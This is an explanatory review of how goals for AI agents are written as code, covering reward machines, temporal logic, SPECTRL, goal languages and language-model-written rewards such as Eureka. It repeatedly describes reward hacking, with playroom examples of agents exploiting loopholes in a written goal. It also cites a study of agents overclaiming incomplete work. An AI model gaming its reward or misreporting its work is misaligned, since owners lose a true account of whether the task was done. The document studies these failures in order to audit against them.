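# Writing an AI agent's goals as code: reward programs and goal languages between fixed grammars and prose

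## Goals in prose, in a fixed grammar and in code

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to bring about some result. Someone has to state that result in a form the system can use. They can describe it in ordinary language, choose it from options designers defined in advance, or write a goal program, which is code that takes the agent's behaviour, or the state of the world it produced, and returns a score or a verdict. Engineers have long written such programs by hand, and in recent years they have also used large language models to write them.

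The form of a goal matters because training pushes an agent towards the goal as written. If the written goal differs from the intended one, the agent can score well on the written goal while failing the intended one, which researchers call reward hacking. An audit examines whether a written goal matches what its owner wants, before or while an agent pursues it. Code is attractive as a possible middle path between prose and a fixed grammar, because it may be easier to audit than prose and still able to state almost any goal.

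### Reinforcement learning in a playroom

A robot is in a playroom with three balls and one bin. Its owner wants it to "put the balls in the bin", and each attempt lasts 200 steps. Reinforcement learning can train such a robot by trial and error, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, sets out the method's vocabulary. At each step the agent receives the state, here the positions of the robot, balls and bin. It chooses an action, such as driving forward or closing its gripper, and then receives the next state and a reward, which is always a single number. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over an attempt, R₁ + R₂ + … + R₂₀₀. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one attempt.

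Sutton and Barto base all this on what they call the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one number received over time. In their examples, which are close to the playroom, a robot that collects empty cans might get +1 for each can and nothing otherwise, and a robot arm that moves objects might get +1 for each object placed, less a small penalty for jerky motion. They also treat the reward computation as outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This separation lets an auditor examine the goal apart from the policy.

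### Rewards for learning and checks for success

A reward function is a goal program that returns a number at each step, and the agent is trained to maximise the total. A success check is a goal program that returns pass or fail for a finished attempt. For the playroom, a very short check can pass an attempt if all three balls are in the bin at step 200. This check is close to useless as a training signal at the start. A robot that moves at random will almost never get three balls into a bin in 200 steps, so nearly every attempt gets the same failing result. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes more generally that a signal at the end of the task cannot separate an action that helped from one that undid earlier progress. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which gives extra reward for partial progress, such as a little for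 approaching a ball and more for lifting it.

A success check and a reward function can look quite different for the same goal. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model writes training tasks in Python. In one example, a robot is told to run forward. The success check tests whether the robot's position along one axis has passed a threshold. The reward function rewards speed along that axis and cyclic joint movements that resemble natural running, so it also includes an assumption about how the robot should run.

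Sutton and Barto warn against putting such views into a reward. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might take them and still lose the game. They advise that the reward express what the designer wants achieved and leave the method to the agent. Followed strictly, this advice leaves the playroom robot with a check it cannot learn from. Practitioners therefore break it by adding shaping terms, and each term can make the written goal differ from the intended one. For example, a robot that gets a small reward for every step its gripper spends near a ball may get the most reward by hovering there.

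Faldor and colleagues consider the success check less exposed to reward hacking, since it plays no part in the agent's learning. That protection lasts only while the check and the reward program are separate. In work on language-model agents they often are not, because the success check, which researchers there call a verifier, can also supply the training reward. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, define a verifier as an executable program that returns PASS or FAIL for any candidate solution, and they require it to accept every valid solution and reject the invalid ones. This requirement is harder to meet than the task itself, which needs only one valid solution. The playroom check must pass a robot that carries the balls to the bin one at a time, one that rolls them there and one that brings the bin to the balls, if the owner would accept all three.

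### Three ways to state a goal

A fixed grammar consists of a closed list of parts and rules for joining them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which agents play games with coloured objects. The parts are predicates, which are named true-or-false tests of whether one thing is, or is not, near, on, seeing or holding another. A goal joins predicates with "and" into options, and joins the options with "or". For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or stand near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent. The reward is 1 at every step where all the predicates in at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise.

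Each goal in this grammar labels every possible combination of true and false predicates as rewarded or unrewarded. Two goals are identical if they reward the same combinations, whatever their wording. For example, "see a purple sphere or do not see one" equals "hold a yellow cube or do not hold one", because both always give a reward. The fraction of combinations on which two goals disagree gives a measure of the distance between them. The fraction that a goal leaves unrewarded gives a measure of its difficulty, and if that fraction is 0 or 1 the goal is trivial, since every policy does equally well. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) used an earlier grammar, which generated descriptions of every achievable goal in a small simulated world. The grammar let its designers divide those goals into training and test sets and identify sentence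 patterns, such as growing a piece of furniture, that no agent could satisfy.

Such grammars can hold a very large number of goals. With about 200 predicates and three options of three predicates each, XLand has more than 10¹⁸, but they are limited in kind. XLand's predicates do not cover bins. Its reward depends only on the current state, so no XLand goal can require that the purple sphere go in before the yellow one, or that nobody drop anything on the way. Anyone who wants such a goal has to extend the grammar first.

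With prose the difficulty is reversed. A model judge is a language model, or a model that handles both images and text, that is asked whether an agent met a goal stated in prose. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a game-playing agent trained with Google's Gemini model as the judge. Gemini set the tasks in ordinary language and scored the attempts from the screen's pixels and the written goal, without access to the game's internal variables. The developers call this a universal reward function, one that can provide a reward for any possible task, and they trained the agent on the experience Gemini scored.

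With such a judge, the goal "Put the balls in the bin" would work in rooms nobody had planned for. But the sentence doesn't specify whether a ball counts if it rests on the rim, or if it went in at step 120 and bounced out again, or whether the bin may end up on its side. The judge settles these points case by case, so a reader can learn the answers only by running it. Zhang and colleagues note that goals in language are easy to supply but can leave the physical details of a task unspecified, especially when the task is long or has many parts.

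Anyone who writes a goal as code has to settle such points in the text. To write the playroom check, someone has to choose a test for "in the bin", perhaps that the centre of the ball lies inside the walls and below the rim, and anyone who can read the program can see which test they chose. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a setting much like the playroom, a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other toys. They translated 98 of the games by hand into a goal language, a small formal language for stating goals. They argue that programs make the meaning of a goal explicit, since each element has a defined role, and that one can run the program on recorded behaviour to see what score it gives.

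General-purpose programming languages can express more goals than fixed grammars. Eureka and OMNI-EPIC have a language model write goals in Python. The more recent *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) has a model build up a library of Python goals for an agent in simulated worlds. Each goal has a yes-or-no success condition, such as having at least one stone pickaxe in the inventory. The model writes and revises the programs, but only the policy and the goal code run while the agent acts and collects reward. An auditor therefore needs only the code and the variables it reads to work out the reward.

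Faldor and colleagues chose code in 2024 for a different reason. In their preliminary tests, vision-language models were not yet accurate enough to judge success. *SIMA 2* trained an agent on a model's scores only about a year later, so this reason has weakened, and the case for code now depends much more on whether people can inspect it.

### The two halves of the middle-path claim

The middle-path claim combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people and tools can inspect a goal written in code, and the second is that code can express an open-ended range of goals.

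To test whether a goal is easier to inspect as code or as prose, one could give some reviewers the playroom goal as a program and others the same goal as prose, show both groups a set of trajectories, and count how often each group correctly predicts the verdict. One could also plant a fault in the goal and count how many reviewers in each group find it. Readability alone does not ensure that reviewers will find a fault. Zhang and colleagues call reward code relatively interpretable, but add that a program may be precise about what it computes and still be misaligned with the intended behaviour, because the available variables miss something that matters. To catch this, a reviewer has to notice what is missing, which is harder than following the code that is there.

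*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) defines expressiveness exactly. It treats a goal as a ranking of policies from better to worse. One way of stating goals is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking the other can. The paper compares 17 ways of stating goals and argues that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

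Some of their results are counterintuitive. Linear temporal logic, a formal language built on words such as "always" and "until", labels each trajectory true or false. When nothing is random, it can therefore give policies only two different scores, so it cannot rank three policies that bin three balls, two balls and one ball. Reward machines, finite-state automata that give reward as listed facts become true, can produce this ranking, but they cannot reproduce some scores that temporal logic gives. Suppose the robot must never knock over the bin during an endless run. Any fixed chance of a knock per step makes a knock certain eventually, so the temporal-logic score falls from 1 to 0 as soon as that chance rises above zero. A reward machine cannot reproduce this drop because the value it assigns changes only gradually as the policy changes.

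Faldor and colleagues point out that Python is Turing complete, meaning that it can express any computation, so it could in principle define any computable environment. But a goal program that scores one attempt at a time cannot express every goal. Subramani and colleagues prove that no such score can express the goal of reaching an outcome with at least a given probability, with no preference for anything higher. For example, an owner who wants the balls binned in half of all attempts, and does not care about more, cannot express that goal as a per-attempt score whose average training maximises. A model judge that scores single attempts against a prose goal has the same limit, so this is not a reason to prefer prose.

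In practice, the main limit on a goal program is the data it can read. A simulator provides the exact position of each ball, but with a camera in a real playroom, someone must supply a labelling function, the code or model that decides from sensor data which predicates are true. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues consider programmatic goals most effective in simulation or in instrumented environments. A practical test of expressiveness would therefore start with goals that people stated without thinking about code, and count how many become programs whose results those people accept. Davidson and colleagues came close to this when they translated 98 games, after excluding six as unclear or underspecified and two as too complex to model. That proportion somewhat overstates how well code can express goals, because they had asked for games with a scoring system and extended their language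 as they translated. They also doubt that "I want to do well in school" has an obvious program.

The same program also has to be both as expressive as prose and easier to inspect. A Python function that sends the sentence "put the balls in the bin" to a language model and returns the answer is a goal program. It is as expressive as prose, but no easier to inspect. The claim is therefore meaningful only for programs that state unusual goals and whose meaning can be read from their own text.

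### What "auditable" means

The word "auditable" covers at least four different properties, and a goal can have some of them without the rest:

1. Can a person who reads the goal tell what counts as success?
2. Can a tool prove things about the goal?
3. Does the goal give the same verdict each time on the same behaviour?
4. Does the goal predict what an agent trained on it will do?

People and tools catch different faults. A parent reading the playroom program may notice that it never mentions the bin lying on its side. A tool would miss this, but it might prove that the total reward never exceeds 3 on any trajectory the robot could produce. No reader could check all those trajectories one at a time.

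There are good measurements of how consistent model judges are. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four judges by submitting identical inputs ten times, with the model version fixed and the parameter that controls random variation in the output set to zero. Verdicts still changed, at rates from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge and the test. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was around 5% overall and about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Its rankings of whole models barely moved, because the changes in individual verdicts averaged out.

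Those judges mostly compared pairs of chatbot answers, which differs from deciding whether a robot finished its task. A closer case is *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether agents that had left a review incomplete admitted it. The judge ruled on each case eight times and gave the same verdict all eight times in 705 of 774 cases (91.1%). Majority voting can make verdicts more consistent, but it requires more trials. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the verdict of 50 trials with 95% probability. Ordinary goal code run on a recorded trajectory needs only one trial if it draws no random numbers and calls no model, because it gives the same verdict every time, even when that verdict is wrong.

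Prediction is the most demanding of the four. A goal's text determines at most a ranking of policies, and training may stop well short of the top of that ranking. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings, not just the best policy under each goal, partly because finding the best policy is sometimes infeasible. Suppose the playroom program gives a reward of +1 whenever a ball enters the bin. A parent can understand that rule completely, and the program will always give the same trajectory the same score. But a robot trained on it may put all three balls away, or it may spend its 200 steps lifting one ball out and dropping it back in.

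## Writing the goal in a restricted language

The rule "+1 whenever a ball enters the bin" can reward the same ball many times because it keeps no record of earlier rewards. Restricted goal languages can let a goal use such a record. Each language fixes which facts a goal may mention, how it may refer to the past, and how it may compute a score from this information.

### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps its record in a finite set of states. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, define it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, AP, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ with these parts:

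- U is the finite set of states, u₀ is the state in which every attempt starts, and F contains the states that end an attempt.
- AP is the list of propositions. A proposition is a predicate applied to particular objects, such as in_bin(ball 1).
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current state and the set of propositions that are true now, and returns the next state.
- δᵣ is the reward function. It takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

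A labelling function L maps each environment state s to L(s), the set of propositions that hold in s. At step t the machine receives L(sₜ) as input, not the positions of the balls. It gives the reward δᵣ(uₜ₋₁, L(sₜ)) and moves to uₜ = δᵤ(uₜ₋₁, L(sₜ)).

For "put the balls in the bin", three propositions are enough, each true when a particular ball is in the bin. The four states below record the most balls that have been in the bin at once.

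| Current state | No ball in the bin | Exactly one | Exactly two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (start) | stay, 0 | go to u₁, +1 | go to u₂, +2 | go to u₃, +3 |
| u₁ | stay, 0 | stay, 0 | go to u₂, +1 | go to u₃, +2 |
| u₂ | stay, 0 | stay, 0 | stay, 0 | go to u₃, +1 |
| u₃ (end) | – | – | – | – |

If the robot drops ball 1 into the bin, lifts it out and drops it in again, the old rule gives a total reward of 2. The machine gives +1 for the first drop and moves to u₁, where a single ball in the bin earns nothing more.

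The table also ends the attempt as soon as all three balls are in the bin together, so a ball that is about to bounce out still counts, which the owner may not want. An owner who cares about what is in the bin at step 200 needs a different machine. Its state is the number of balls in the bin now, its reward is the new number minus the old one, and it has no end state. If kₜ is the number at step t, the total reward is (k₁ − k₀) + … + (k₂₀₀ − k₁₉₉), which equals k₂₀₀ − k₀. If the bin starts empty, this is the number of balls in it at the end. Lifting a ball out and dropping it back gains nothing, because the rewards are −1 and +1.

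Because the first machine has memory, the same drop earns 1 in u₀ and 0 in u₁, so the reward cannot be predicted from the positions of things alone. When training a policy, Li and colleagues therefore give it the machine's state as an extra input. The reward then depends only on the policy's inputs, so standard reinforcement learning applies again.

Reward machines suit goals with stages or loops, and goals where partial success should count. They are clumsy for a rule such as "never tip the bin over", because it adds a transition to every state in the table.

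### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic can state such a rule in one line. It adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

- F p, read "eventually p", is true if p holds at some step from now on.
- G p, read "always p", is true if p holds at every step from now on.
- p U q, read "p until q", is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

If in₁ means that ball 1 is in the bin, then "G upright" requires the bin to stay upright, and "(not in₂) U in₁" requires ball 2 to stay out until ball 1 goes in. "F (in₁ and in₂ and in₃)" requires a moment when all three balls are in the bin. "F in₁ and F in₂ and F in₃" looks almost the same but is weaker, because a robot can satisfy it by putting each ball in and taking it out before fetching the next. People often misread formulas like these, as a later section describes. The operators can also be combined, as in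 "F G in₁", which requires ball 1 to be in the bin from some step onwards. In a 200-step attempt, this just means that ball 1 is in the bin at step 200.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes how most methods train an agent on such a formula. They convert it into an automaton, combine the automaton's states with those of the environment, and construct a reward for the combined system that should lead the agent to satisfy the formula. In Shao's view, the existing methods that guarantee an optimal policy are impractical because they need too much experience and give no clear way to choose the settings on which the guarantee depends.

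Li and colleagues note that reward machines can express everything that temporal logic can over finite sequences, so the conversion loses nothing for attempts with a last step. The two differ on endless runs, as with the bin that a robot must never knock over. For the playroom, the choice is therefore mostly a matter of convenience. Prohibitions and ordering rules are shorter to write in temporal logic, but it gives no credit for partial success.

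### SPECTRL: compiling a goal into a shaped reward

Neither notation gives useful feedback to a robot that still moves at random, so someone has to add reward shaping. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) restricts temporal logic so that a compiler can derive the shaping from the goal.

Their language, SPECTRL, has four constructs. "Achieve b" requires b to hold at some step, and "φ ensuring b" requires the agent to carry out φ while b holds at every step. "φ₁; φ₂" means one task and then the other, and "φ₁ or φ₂" accepts either. A playroom goal could be:

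(achieve in₁; achieve (in₁ and in₂); achieve (in₁ and in₂ and in₃)) ensuring upright

This version requires the balls to be handled in a fixed order. To accept any order, the owner would have to either join six such sequences with "or" or write only the last "achieve" and lose the intermediate stages.

For each basic predicate, the user also supplies a number that is positive exactly when the predicate is true and larger when it holds more strongly. For in₁, this could be the distance from the ball's centre to the nearest wall of the bin, made negative when the ball is outside. "And" takes the smaller of two numbers, and "or" takes the larger. The compiler then builds a task monitor, an automaton with registers that store real numbers, such as the closest the robot has come to an obstacle. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that finite-state reward machines cannot store such quantities.

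A finished attempt keeps its original score. An unfinished one gets

a + 2C(d − D) + ℓ

where a measures how close the robot came to completing the stage it was in when the attempt ended, and C is an upper bound on the size of a. The number of transitions on the longest path from the start to that stage is d, and D is the largest such number in the monitor. Every finished attempt scores more than ℓ. Suppose that C is 1, ℓ is 0 and D is 3, one step for each ball. An attempt that ends before the first stage is complete then scores between −7 and −5. With one stage complete it scores between −5 and −3, with two between −3 and −1, and a finished attempt scores above 0. Coming closer to the next stage helps, but no amount of hovering near a ball can beat getting further through the task.

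Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if one attempt scores higher than another before shaping, it also scores higher afterwards. This preserves the optimal policy when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, training maximises the average score, and shaping can change which policy has the higher average even though it keeps individual attempts in order. With the numbers above, a policy that finishes half its attempts with a score of 0.5 and gets nowhere in the rest, scoring −6, averages −2.75. A policy that always stops after two stages scores −2, so it has a better average although it never finishes. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that their shaping also works well in practice when outcomes are random.

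The SPECTRL experiments used a simulated robot that moves in a plane, with seven goals that ranged from reaching one point while avoiding an obstacle to visiting five points in order. The success rate came close to 100% in every run on five of the goals, and in four of five runs on the two longest. Two earlier methods without a task monitor did poorly on the three longest goals, where the right move from a given position depends on which points the robot has already visited. SPECTRL is a good choice for physical movement when the user can measure how close the robot is to meeting each condition.

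### A language built from 98 invented games

Whereas SPECTRL's designers chose its constructs before writing goals in them, Davidson and colleagues fitted a language to goals that people had already invented. They first tried to translate the 98 games into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems in which a user states the end state of a plan and preferences about how to reach it. They extended the notation whenever a game contained something it couldn't express.

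A program in the resulting language has two required sections. The preferences describe patterns of play, and the scoring section turns counts of those patterns into points. An optional setup section states how to arrange the room, and whether each condition must last through the game or may change. An optional terminal section ends the game at a given time, score or count. The core of the playroom goal takes a few lines:

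```
(:constraints
  (preference ballInBin
    (exists (?b - ball ?h - hexagonal_bin)
      (at-end (in ?h ?b)))))
(:scoring
  (count-once-per-objects ballInBin))
```

The preference matches any ball ?b and bin ?h where the ball is in the bin when play ends. The scoring line gives one point for each different ball-bin pair, so the score ranges from 0 to 3. Even here a reader needs the manual, because "in" takes the container first, and a reader used to English word order could take the line to mean that the bin is inside the ball.

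Patterns that unfold over time use "then", followed by conditions on consecutive stretches of play. "Once" requires a condition in a single state, and "hold" requires it in every state until the next condition is met. "Hold-while" also requires certain events to happen during that time, such as the ball touching a ramp. A throw into the bin becomes three conditions: "once" for the player holding the ball, "hold" for the ball moving with nobody holding it, and "once" for the ball lying still in the bin.

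Eight counting operators determine how such patterns score points. With "count", every successful throw scores, so a player can fetch the same ball and throw it in again. This is fine in a throwing game but reproduces the loophole if the owner wants a tidy room. With "count-once-per-objects", each ball scores only once. A reviewer who knows the operators can find the loophole by checking which one the program uses.

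People reused some patterns heavily. Davidson and colleagues counted the distinct combinations of a time operator and the predicates under it, ignoring which objects they named, and found 126. Five of these made up 47.5% of all uses. Another 63 appeared only once each and together made up about 12% of uses, but a language limited to the common patterns could not have expressed many of the games.

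To check the translations, the researchers ran the programs on 382 recordings of people playing in the simulated room. The games had 249 components (setup conditions and preferences), and at least one player satisfied 226 of them. Of the 98 inventors, 86 satisfied at least one component of their own game and 56 satisfied all of them. This is modest evidence that the programs match what people meant. Some players may have tried and failed, and the check would not reveal a program that also accepts play its inventor would have rejected.

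A restricted language also lets a computer generate new goals by rearranging the parts of old ones. The researchers' generator scores each program with a weighted sum of 89 features, such as its size, whether it uses every variable it defines, and whether any recorded player satisfied its predicates. They learned the weights by comparing the 98 human games with about 100,000 damaged copies, in which they replaced a random part of the program with other grammatical code. An evolutionary search then mutated and recombined programs, and kept the best one in each of 2,000 categories of game. Of more than 6 million programs drawn at random from the grammar, only 11 passed a basic check for coherence.

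One hundred people then rated games on seven scales from 1 to 5. The games were either invented by people, generated in the same categories as the human games ("matched"), or generated in categories with no human games ("unmatched"). Ratings of human and matched games did not differ significantly on any scale. Participants rated unmatched games as less understandable, less fun to play, less fun to watch and less human-like than human games. The average human-likeness ratings were 2.81 for human games, 2.67 for matched games and 2.12 for unmatched games.

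The raters read English descriptions that GPT-4, a language model, had produced from the programs, and never saw the programs themselves. The study therefore measures how sensible the goals seemed, not whether people can read the language. This matters for an audit because a program can be grammatical and use only familiar predicates, yet contain a term whose sign is the opposite of what people would expect. One matched game, for example, awards points for throwing balls and deducts points when they land in the bin.

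A language like this is a good choice when a score depends on counts over many objects. But extending it takes considerable work. Davidson and colleagues left a few rarely used predicates out of their interpreter because these were complex to implement.

### Language models that write reward machines

Until recently, an expert had to write each reward machine by hand. *ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o instead. The model takes a description of the task and an image of the environment, and writes the automaton, Python code for the labelling function, and a short English instruction for each state. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person may approve or correct the result. During training, the policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so what it learns about picking up a blue key can help it pick up a red one.

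The generated machines helped agents learn hard tasks. An agent with a generated machine solved all three grid-world puzzles, which had locked doors, hidden keys and obstacles, while the comparison agents made no progress. In a world modelled on Minecraft, the environment rewards only mining a diamond, so the machine added rewards for collecting wood, stone and iron on the way. The agent with the machine consistently completed the sequence, while the agent without it barely started. These results show that the models split tasks into useful stages. They are weaker evidence that the models state goals correctly, because the agents also received the environment's own reward for the real goal.

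Castanyer and colleagues tested correctness separately by having open-weight models of different sizes write machines for 1,000 small grid-world tasks. Larger models produced correct machines and code more often. Mistral-Small was better at writing the automaton than the labelling code. A language model graded the output, so its errors affect these results.

*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a stricter test, which checks whether machines written by an open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, give the same rewards as machines written by experts on every possible sequence of labels. The rewards matched in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six machines were malformed. When the model was given the experts' propositions instead of having to invent its own, it succeeded in all 120. This exact comparison is possible because the machines are finite, whereas no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary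 Python programs always give the same result.

The system also replaces the labelling code with a vision-language model that determines from images which propositions hold, so training needs no access to a simulator's internal variables. The table gives success rates for some of the 12 tasks. In the first column of figures, the reward comes from a vision-language model that judges whether the agent completed the task, given the full written command. In the other two, a reward machine provides the reward, using labels from the model in one and true labels in the other.

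| Task | Model judges whole task | Machine, model's labels | Machine, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit three triangles in a set order | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot arm: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm: put cube in drawer | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot arm: close drawer and window, lock both | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 3D room: pick up three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

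The machine did better in every task, which suggests that asking a model many small questions works better than asking one large one. Part of the machine's advantage comes from more frequent reward, since it rewards stages of a task as well as completion, while the judge rewards only completion. Frequent reward does not explain the whole gap, because a second baseline, in which the model estimated progress throughout the attempt, also did much worse than the machine on every task. Experts wrote the machines and propositions used for these success rates, so the results test the labelling and the training but not the generated goals.

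Labelling errors are particularly harmful to a goal with memory, because one false label can move the machine into the wrong state and leave it there. Parac and Ardon therefore keep a probability for each state of the machine. Suppose a playroom has one ball, and on any given step there is a 1% chance that it has just landed in the bin. The model reports "in the bin" 90% of the time when this is true and 5% when it is false. After one such report, the probability that the ball is in the bin is 0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 15%, so the agent receives a reward of about 0.15 instead of 1. This method raised success on the task of closing and locking from 0.16 to 0.53. The gap to 0.97 remained mainly because the model had difficulty recognising a closed drawer or window.

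These systems define part of the goal in the labelling function, outside the reward machine, so an auditor has to check both. The playroom table can be correct while the language model's code for in_bin(ball 1) tests only whether the ball is within 30 centimetres of the bin's centre. A robot could then earn full reward by leaving all three balls on the floor beside the bin. A reviewer can find this error by reading the code. Li and colleagues instead train a classifier on recordings that people have labelled, and its output determines whether the proposition counts as true. A labelling function of this kind has no readable text, so the auditor has to test it.

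### What these languages cannot express

A reward machine, as Li and colleagues define it, gives the same rewards to any two attempts that produce the same sequence of labels. A robot that carries the balls carefully and one that breaks a lamp on the way both earn 3 from the playroom machine, because none of its propositions refers to the lamp. Adding broken(lamp) is easy, but someone has to think of it first. Castanyer and colleagues use a looser definition, in which the reward may also depend directly on the environment's state and the agent's action. Such a machine can reward the two robots differently, but its table of states and propositions no longer contains the whole goal.

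Finite machines also cannot keep an unbounded count. Suppose a robot works an open-ended shift and must take out exactly as many balls as it puts in. A machine with n states must be in the same state after two different numbers of balls between 0 and n, and from then on it treats those two cases alike. Parac and Ardon name counting as a limit of their approach, and Castanyer and colleagues mention pushdown reward machines, an extension that adds a stack as extra memory. In the playroom, the practical problem is the size of the state table. Three balls need only four states, but a count that can go up to 200 may need as many as 201, and a table that long would be tedious to check.

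A reward machine can still give +1 for each of an unlimited number of events, because the sum accumulates outside the machine, but it cannot use that sum. Davidson and colleagues' language can use such counts, since its scoring section may multiply one count by another and its terminal section may end the game at a given total.

These limits keep a goal small enough for its owner to check every case. Three propositions give eight possible labels, so the three active states of the first playroom machine have 24 cases, and a parent could go through them all. Tools can also prove properties of such goals, as a later section explains, and a machine's stages can serve as a ready-made sequence of lessons for an agent.

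Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that a special language makes sense only for a family of tasks, because someone must build a compiler for each language. If the family is large, the effort can be worthwhile. Ludii, a language for describing board games and similar games, has a library of more than 1,400 games, some from designers with little or no programming experience. For the near future, Soemers and colleagues suggest that a language model translate a user's prose into such a language, so that the user can correct the result before anything runs. This works only if the language's vocabulary covers what the user wants.

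## Having a language model write the goal in Python

A language model that writes a goal in Python can define new predicates instead of relying only on a goal language's vocabulary, provided the simulator exposes the positions, speeds or contacts that those predicates read. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the function using the training results.

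### A first draft for the playroom

Suppose a model receives the sentence "put the balls in the bin" and a list of the variables in a playroom simulator. It might produce a first draft like this invented one:

```python
BALLS = ["ball_1", "ball_2", "ball_3"]

def in_bin(ball, state):
    # Offset of the ball's centre from the centre of the bin's floor, in metres
    x, y, z = state.position[ball] - state.position["bin"]
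    return abs(x) < 0.2 and abs(y) < 0.2 and 0 < z < 0.3

def reward(previous, state):
    entered = sum(in_bin(b, state) and not in_bin(b, previous) for b in BALLS)
    held = any(state.gripper_holds[b] for b in BALLS)
    components = {
        "ball_enters_bin": 1.0 * entered,
        "ball_held": 0.1 * held,
    }
    return sum(components.values()), components
```

The bin is 40 cm square and 30 cm high. The function compares two consecutive states and gives +1 each time a ball enters the bin. It also gives +0.1, as reward shaping, for every step the gripper holds a ball. It returns the sum and each of the two amounts under its own name, so whoever revises the function can see how much each term contributed.

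### Eureka: revising a reward from training statistics

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the loop that later systems adapt. It cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Eureka automates the trial and error, starting from a fitness function F that can score any trained policy. A training algorithm A uses reward code R to produce a policy A(R), and the aim is to find the R with the highest F(A(R)). For the playroom, F could be the share of attempts that end with all three balls in the bin.

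The loop runs as follows:

1. The model, GPT-4 in these experiments, receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables.
2. It writes 16 reward programs independently of each other. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. The system trains a policy on each program that runs, and scores the policy with F.
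4. It takes the program with the best score and writes a text summary of its training, which lists the value of F and of each reward component at several points.
5. The model receives that program and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

After five iterations, the system returns the best program it has found. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, so one task could involve 400 candidate programs, and each one that executed needed its own training run.

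The summary matters because F shows that a policy failed but not why. If "ball_held" stayed at zero throughout training in the playroom, the robot never learned to grip a ball, and the model could add a reward for approaching one.

In one printed example of such revisions, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so keeping the fingers away increased the reward. The revised version gives more reward as the fingertip gets closer. The model also changed a constant and added a penalty for fast rotation. The name "angular_velocity_penalty" suggests that the penalty grows with speed, but it shrinks exponentially, from 0.2 just above the threshold speed of 0.5 to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. Anyone who works through the formula can find this fault, but the search may leave it in place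 because it selects programs by F and never checks whether a term does what its name suggests.

The experiments covered 29 tasks with 10 kinds of simulated robot. The generated rewards did at least as well as expert-written ones on 24 of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the training settings had been chosen to suit their rewards, so the comparison did not favour the model. The method also trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen when combined with a sequence of increasingly difficult lessons.

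Eureka needs F in advance. For 20 of the tasks, F was a pass-or-fail success check that came with the benchmark. Eureka therefore automates the hard, tedious work of shaping a reward, but only after a person has written the goal. If the playroom check wrongly accepted a ball resting on the rim, the search would favour reward programs that lead the agent to leave the ball there.

### Text2Reward: corrections from people who watch the robot

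*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a person's comments instead of a fitness function to guide revisions. Its model, also GPT-4, receives an instruction, a compact description of the environment as Python classes, and a list of useful mathematical functions. In some experiments it also receives one similar instruction with working reward code. The system runs the model's code and sends any error message back to the model until the code runs. This step cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. It catches faults such as mismatched array sizes, but it can't catch a program that runs without error and rewards the wrong thing.

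After each round of training, a person watches videos of the robot and comments in ordinary language, and the model revises the code. One instruction told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, without specifying which way up. The robot first learned to lie the wrong way up, and one comment about its torso's orientation fixed this. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to almost 100% when the first draft of the code had drawn on a similar example. The gain was smaller when the first draft was poor.

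On 13 of 17 tasks with robot arms and other manipulators, policies trained with the generated rewards performed about as well as those trained with expert-written rewards, or better. Two simulated robots also learned six new movements, such as a back flip, with success rates from 94% to 100%. No expert rewards existed for these movements, so the researchers judged success from videos.

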